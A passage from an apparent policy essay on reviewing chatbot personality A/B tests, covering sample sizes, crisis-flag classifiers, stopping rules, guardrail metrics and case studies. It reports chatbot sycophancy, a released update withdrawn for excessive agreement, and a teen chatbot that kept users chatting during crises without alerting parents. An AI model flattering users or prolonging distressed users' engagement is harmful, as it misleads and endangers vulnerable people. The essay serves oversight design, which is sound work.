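n = 7.85 × 0.001539 / 0.0000000196 ≈ 616,000

In a one-week test of that size, the company would expect to flag about 431 users in the control arm and 517 in the test arm, a difference of 86. If it released the test version to 1.2 billion weekly users, the same percentage rise would mean about 168,000 extra flagged users each week.

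With 50,000 users per arm, the expected numbers are 35 and 42. Chance alone often produces a gap of seven between groups that size, so the company would have only about a one in eight chance of detecting the rise. The table shows how the requirement changes with the size of the harm.

| Rise in flagged users | Users needed per arm | Extra flagged users in the test arm | Extra each week after release to 1.2 billion |
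|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,350,000 | 165 | 84,000 |
| 20% | 616,000 | 86 | 168,000 |
| 50% | 112,000 | 39 | 420,000 |
| 100% | 34,000 | 24 | 840,000 |

This is why the elevated tier begins with 50,000 people per arm and then allows more. The first week would very probably reveal whether a version doubled the number of flagged users. If it didn't, the company can expand the test to look for smaller harms. Expanding the test gives a possibly harmful version to more people, but the alternative is usually to release it to everyone without knowing whether it is harmful. For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, two arms of 616,000 people each would include only 0.1% of users.

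A service with one million users can't run such a test. It would have to rely more on simulated conversations and release the new version slowly, keeping a random group of users on the old one for comparison. Large companies should also keep a comparison group, since even a test with 616,000 users per arm would probably miss a 10% rise.

### What a flag can and cannot show

A flag means that software has found words that may indicate psychosis or mania. It doesn't establish that the user has either condition, since they might be writing a novel or asking about a relative. Clinicians also disagree about such conversations. When OpenAI asked them to judge its model's replies in sensitive conversations, they reached the same verdict only 71 to 77% of the time.

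A classifier also makes mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when a condition is rare. Suppose 0.07% of users have these symptoms, and the classifier finds 80% of them but also flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 56 and wrongly flag about 50. If the true rate rose by a fifth, flags would rise by only about a tenth, from 106 to 117. The company would need about 1.4 million users per arm to detect that increase, more than twice as many as with a perfect classifier.

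The errors may also differ between arms. People may tell a warm chatbot things they would not tell a brisk one, so a warmer version could produce more flags without making anyone ill. A version that drove distressed people away could produce fewer flags, because the software can't flag someone who has stopped writing.

Reviewers should therefore also require the company to examine how the chatbot replied to the people it flagged. With 50,000 people in each arm, about 35 per arm would have flagged conversations. If the old version gave a seriously bad reply to 10% of its flagged users and the new version to 40%, the company could probably detect the difference, even though the number of flagged people would be similar in both arms. The company can also replay a worrying conversation to the old version and see within minutes whether it gives the same advice, whereas a doctor can't go back and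 give a patient the other drug.

### When to stop a test

The team has to commit to a stopping rule before the test starts, because once they have seen a promising rise in return visits, they may find reasons to ignore evidence of harm. The rule also has to account for repeated checks, because analysts who check one harm metric daily for two weeks, and stop whenever a difference passes the usual 5% threshold, will stop about one harmless test in five.

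Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, develop p-values that stay reliable however often analysts check the results and whenever they stop the test. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.) This method usually needs more data than a single check at the end. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) applies similar methods to new software, where companies want to catch a defect before it drives users away.

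Not every bad result should end a test. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) describes a system for testing teaching methods that sorts changes by severity. The worst changes shut a test down automatically, while milder ones only trigger an email. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar design for automated testing of recommendation systems, in which software blocks a severely harmful change, sends moderate warnings to people and only monitors other measures.

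A review should require a separate limit for each serious harm. AgentX combines economic measures instead of rejecting a change over a single indicator, so a change can pass despite a loss on one measure if it does well on others. That may be reasonable when a company weighs video views against sales, but it would be dangerous in a test of chatbot personalities, because no number of extra return visits should offset a rise in suicidal conversations.

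For an elevated test, the rules could be:

- Pause the arm if a clinician confirms that a reply encouraged suicide, violence or stopping prescribed medication, and the old version does not give such a reply when the company replays the conversation.
- End the arm if sycophancy in a random sample of replies exceeds the control's by more than one percentage point, on a test that allows for daily checks.
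- Stop adding users if flagged conversations pass the monitoring board's stricter limit, and have clinicians examine a sample if they pass the looser one.
- End the arm if the company can't measure one of the required harms for more than two days.

The last rule removes an incentive to let a broken harm metric stay broken while the engagement metrics keep running.

A stopping rule based on average effects can also miss harm to a minority. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated an experiment on 2,000 people in which the treatment harmed 10% and had no effect on the rest. Because the unaffected 90% diluted the average effect, a common stopping test, applied once halfway through, ended the experiment less than 20% of the time, even when the harm to the minority was one standard deviation.

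The proposed solution, CLASH, has two stages. A machine learning model first estimates how likely the treatment is to be harming each person, based on what the experimenters know about them. An ordinary stopping test then gives more weight to those who are probably being harmed. This works only if the data contain clues to who is vulnerable, and a chatbot company may have to analyse very private conversations to find them. A simpler first step is to choose a few groups in advance, such as the heaviest users and people who often write late at night, and check each separately.

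### What can justify a release

Engagement metrics alone should never justify releasing a version. Return visits could rise because of better help or because of flattery, and even approval ratings can't distinguish between the two. The company should have to show that the version is not meaningfully worse on any harm metric and that it gives users some benefit other than more use, such as fewer errors or more people reporting a month later that the chatbot's advice turned out well.

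Finding no significant difference doesn't show that a version is no worse. If a review accepted that as proof, a small, careless test would pass more easily than a large, careful one. Even if 35 users were flagged in each arm of 50,000, the true rate in the test arm could still be almost 50% higher than in the control arm.

Spotify has a better method, which divides metrics into four kinds (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). Success metrics are those a team hopes to improve, such as minutes of music played. Guardrail metrics must not get worse by more than a set margin. Deterioration metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, raise an alarm if they get significantly worse. Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for example whether the arms contain the intended numbers of users.

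For a guardrail, Spotify uses a non-inferiority test, in which the company has to rule out that the new version worsens the metric by more than a set margin. The new version therefore fails if the test is too small to rule this out. Spotify's example guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, another engagement metric, but a chatbot company could use sycophancy or crisis flags instead.

Requiring a version to pass every guardrail makes a harmful one less likely to pass by luck. Schultzberg and colleagues show that the company therefore doesn't need to make each guardrail test stricter when it adds more, but it does need a bigger experiment. If there are five independent harm metrics and a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that to about 80% requires a 96% chance of passing each test, which takes about 75% more users.

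The independent monitoring board should set the margins, because a company will prefer wide ones, which are easier to test. A 20% margin for signs of psychosis or mania would allow up to 168,000 extra flagged users a week on the largest service. No practical test can rule out a small increase in the rarest and worst harms, so the board should also rely on simulated conversations and on the group kept on the old version after release.

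### Applying the criteria to four tests

#### Fewer bullet points

Suppose a company wants to test a chatbot that writes in paragraphs instead of lists. The test is routine if the content stays the same, but a model trained to avoid lists might also leave things out. For example, a reply about combining two medicines might contain two warnings instead of four. Before the test, the company should compare a few hundred medical, legal and financial answers from each version. If nothing important is missing, the employee committee can approve the test the same day without a special notice. The company should restore any missing warnings before users see the new version.

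#### A warmer default

A test of a warmer default personality belongs in the elevated tier. The company first checks that the new version agrees with users no more often than the old one and handles simulated crises equally well. It then shows users a notice, removes those who opt out and starts the test with 50,000 people per arm.

Suppose that after four weeks return visits are 0.6 percentage points higher and every harm metric is within its margin, but people in the survey are no happier with the help they received. The company should not release the version yet, because it has shown only that people use the chatbot more. The company could reply that people come back because they enjoy the warmth, and that enjoyment is a benefit. That is fair if users still value the warmth in the second survey a month later, when they have seen how the chatbot's advice worked out.

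#### A version that agrees more

The right tier for this test depends on when the new version agrees with users. A chatbot can be too stubborn, for example by insisting on a wrong date after the user has corrected it. If the new version accepts more correct objections and no more false ones, the test belongs in the elevated tier, and the new version may well be an improvement. To find out, the company has to challenge the chatbot both when it is right and when it is wrong, and report the two results separately.

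If the version also endorses more false claims or bad decisions, the company has reason to expect harm. It would need specific consent from volunteers and should limit their conversations to subjects where a mistake would do them little harm. A version like HH would almost certainly have failed the laboratory check, so under these criteria OpenAI could not have run the A/B test that led to its release.

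#### A companion persona for teenagers

If a company wants to offer teenagers a persona that remembers their day and asks how they feel, reviewers should refuse the test until the company has shown that its safeguards work, because some teenagers will probably tell a persona designed for closeness about self-harm or abuse. Adults would have to try the persona first, in what would count as an elevated test.

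Recent evidence gives little reason to trust such safeguards without checking them. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, saying it would notify parents about dangerous chats and act less like a friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports on more than 4,000 prompts tested before and after the launch. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. The chatbot did refuse explicit sexual roleplay.

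Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) also reports that testers found ChatGPT asked fewer of the follow-up questions that keep people talking, but still invited users to stay in the chat during crises. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. Even if OpenAI is right, a company that proposes a more intimate product should have to establish whether its safeguards work before a live test, for example by letting independent testers try the alerts on accounts set up as real families would use them.

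If the safeguards worked, the next step would be a small study approved by an outside ethics committee, with consent from the teenagers and their parents. The company should compare the persona with the ordinary teen version and measure sleep, time with friends and willingness to seek help from an adult. Daily visits would be a misleading measure, since a teenager who talks to the persona every night may be doing well or may have nobody else to talk to.

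### Objections to review

#### Delay

An elevated test would take about a month, plus a few days for laboratory checks and review. OpenAI announced at least five changes of personality in the first five months of 2026, and under these rules it might have made fewer. If a new version is better, everyone outside the test has to wait for it, but the wait does little harm when the improvement is a pleasanter tone. Several tests can run at once on different users, and a staged release can begin after the first survey and be reversed if the second shows a problem. The company should be free to repair a dangerous version immediately, without testing the repair on anyone first.

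#### Rivals who skip review

A careful company may lose users to one that ships whatever people come back to. OpenAI felt this pressure after it released GPT-5, which some users found cold. This is a strong objection to relying on companies to adopt the criteria voluntarily, and the criteria alone don't resolve it. It is a much weaker objection to a law that binds every large company, because then nobody gains by skipping review. Until such a law exists, companies can adopt the parts that cost little, such as the laboratory check for agreement, the notice and a sycophancy metric in every test of tone. These would also help a company avoid having to withdraw an update publicly, as OpenAI had to with HH.

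#### Box-ticking

Review can become a formality in which teams copy the last approved form and committees sign it. Software can prevent some of this by refusing to start a test until someone has entered its harm metrics and their limits, and by pausing the test when a result crosses a limit. An auditor can also count how often review changed a test, because a committee that has approved 400 in a row without changes is probably not reading them.

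Another risk is that teams will train their models to pass the checks. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. That is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but if OpenAI also used the score to decide whether to release the model, it would no longer be independent evidence. OpenAI made a similar mistake with thumbs ratings in 2025. Reviewers should withhold some test conversations, and at least one way of grading them, from the people who train the model.

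#### The privacy cost

To count people in distress, a company has to search users' conversations for signs of it. Many users would object to software labelling them as possibly psychotic, especially if the label stayed on their account, where an employee or a hacker could find it. The company might also be tempted to use the label for advertising.

The sycophancy metric requires far less of this searching than the crisis metric. If 5% of the old version's replies are sycophantic, a random sample of about 8,200 replies from each arm gives the same 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. Software can grade these replies without data on who received them. Counting signs of psychosis or mania is more intrusive, because they are so rare that the software has to search the messages of everyone in the test. The company should keep only the totals for each arm, delete the individual flags after any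 clinical review, and ban all other uses of the flags.

People can also have some control over what the company analyses. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a study that lasted about two weeks, participants could remove particular messages, which the researchers then deleted and left out of the analysis. A chatbot company could offer the same in its follow-up. But people may remove the conversations that would have revealed a harm, which would make the crisis count too low, perhaps by different amounts in each arm.

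Some users will still prefer that nobody search their messages, and the opt-out should let them avoid both the test and its searches. The company would be testing a new personality on the remaining users anyway, and without the searches it would learn whether they came back but not whether the test had hurt them.
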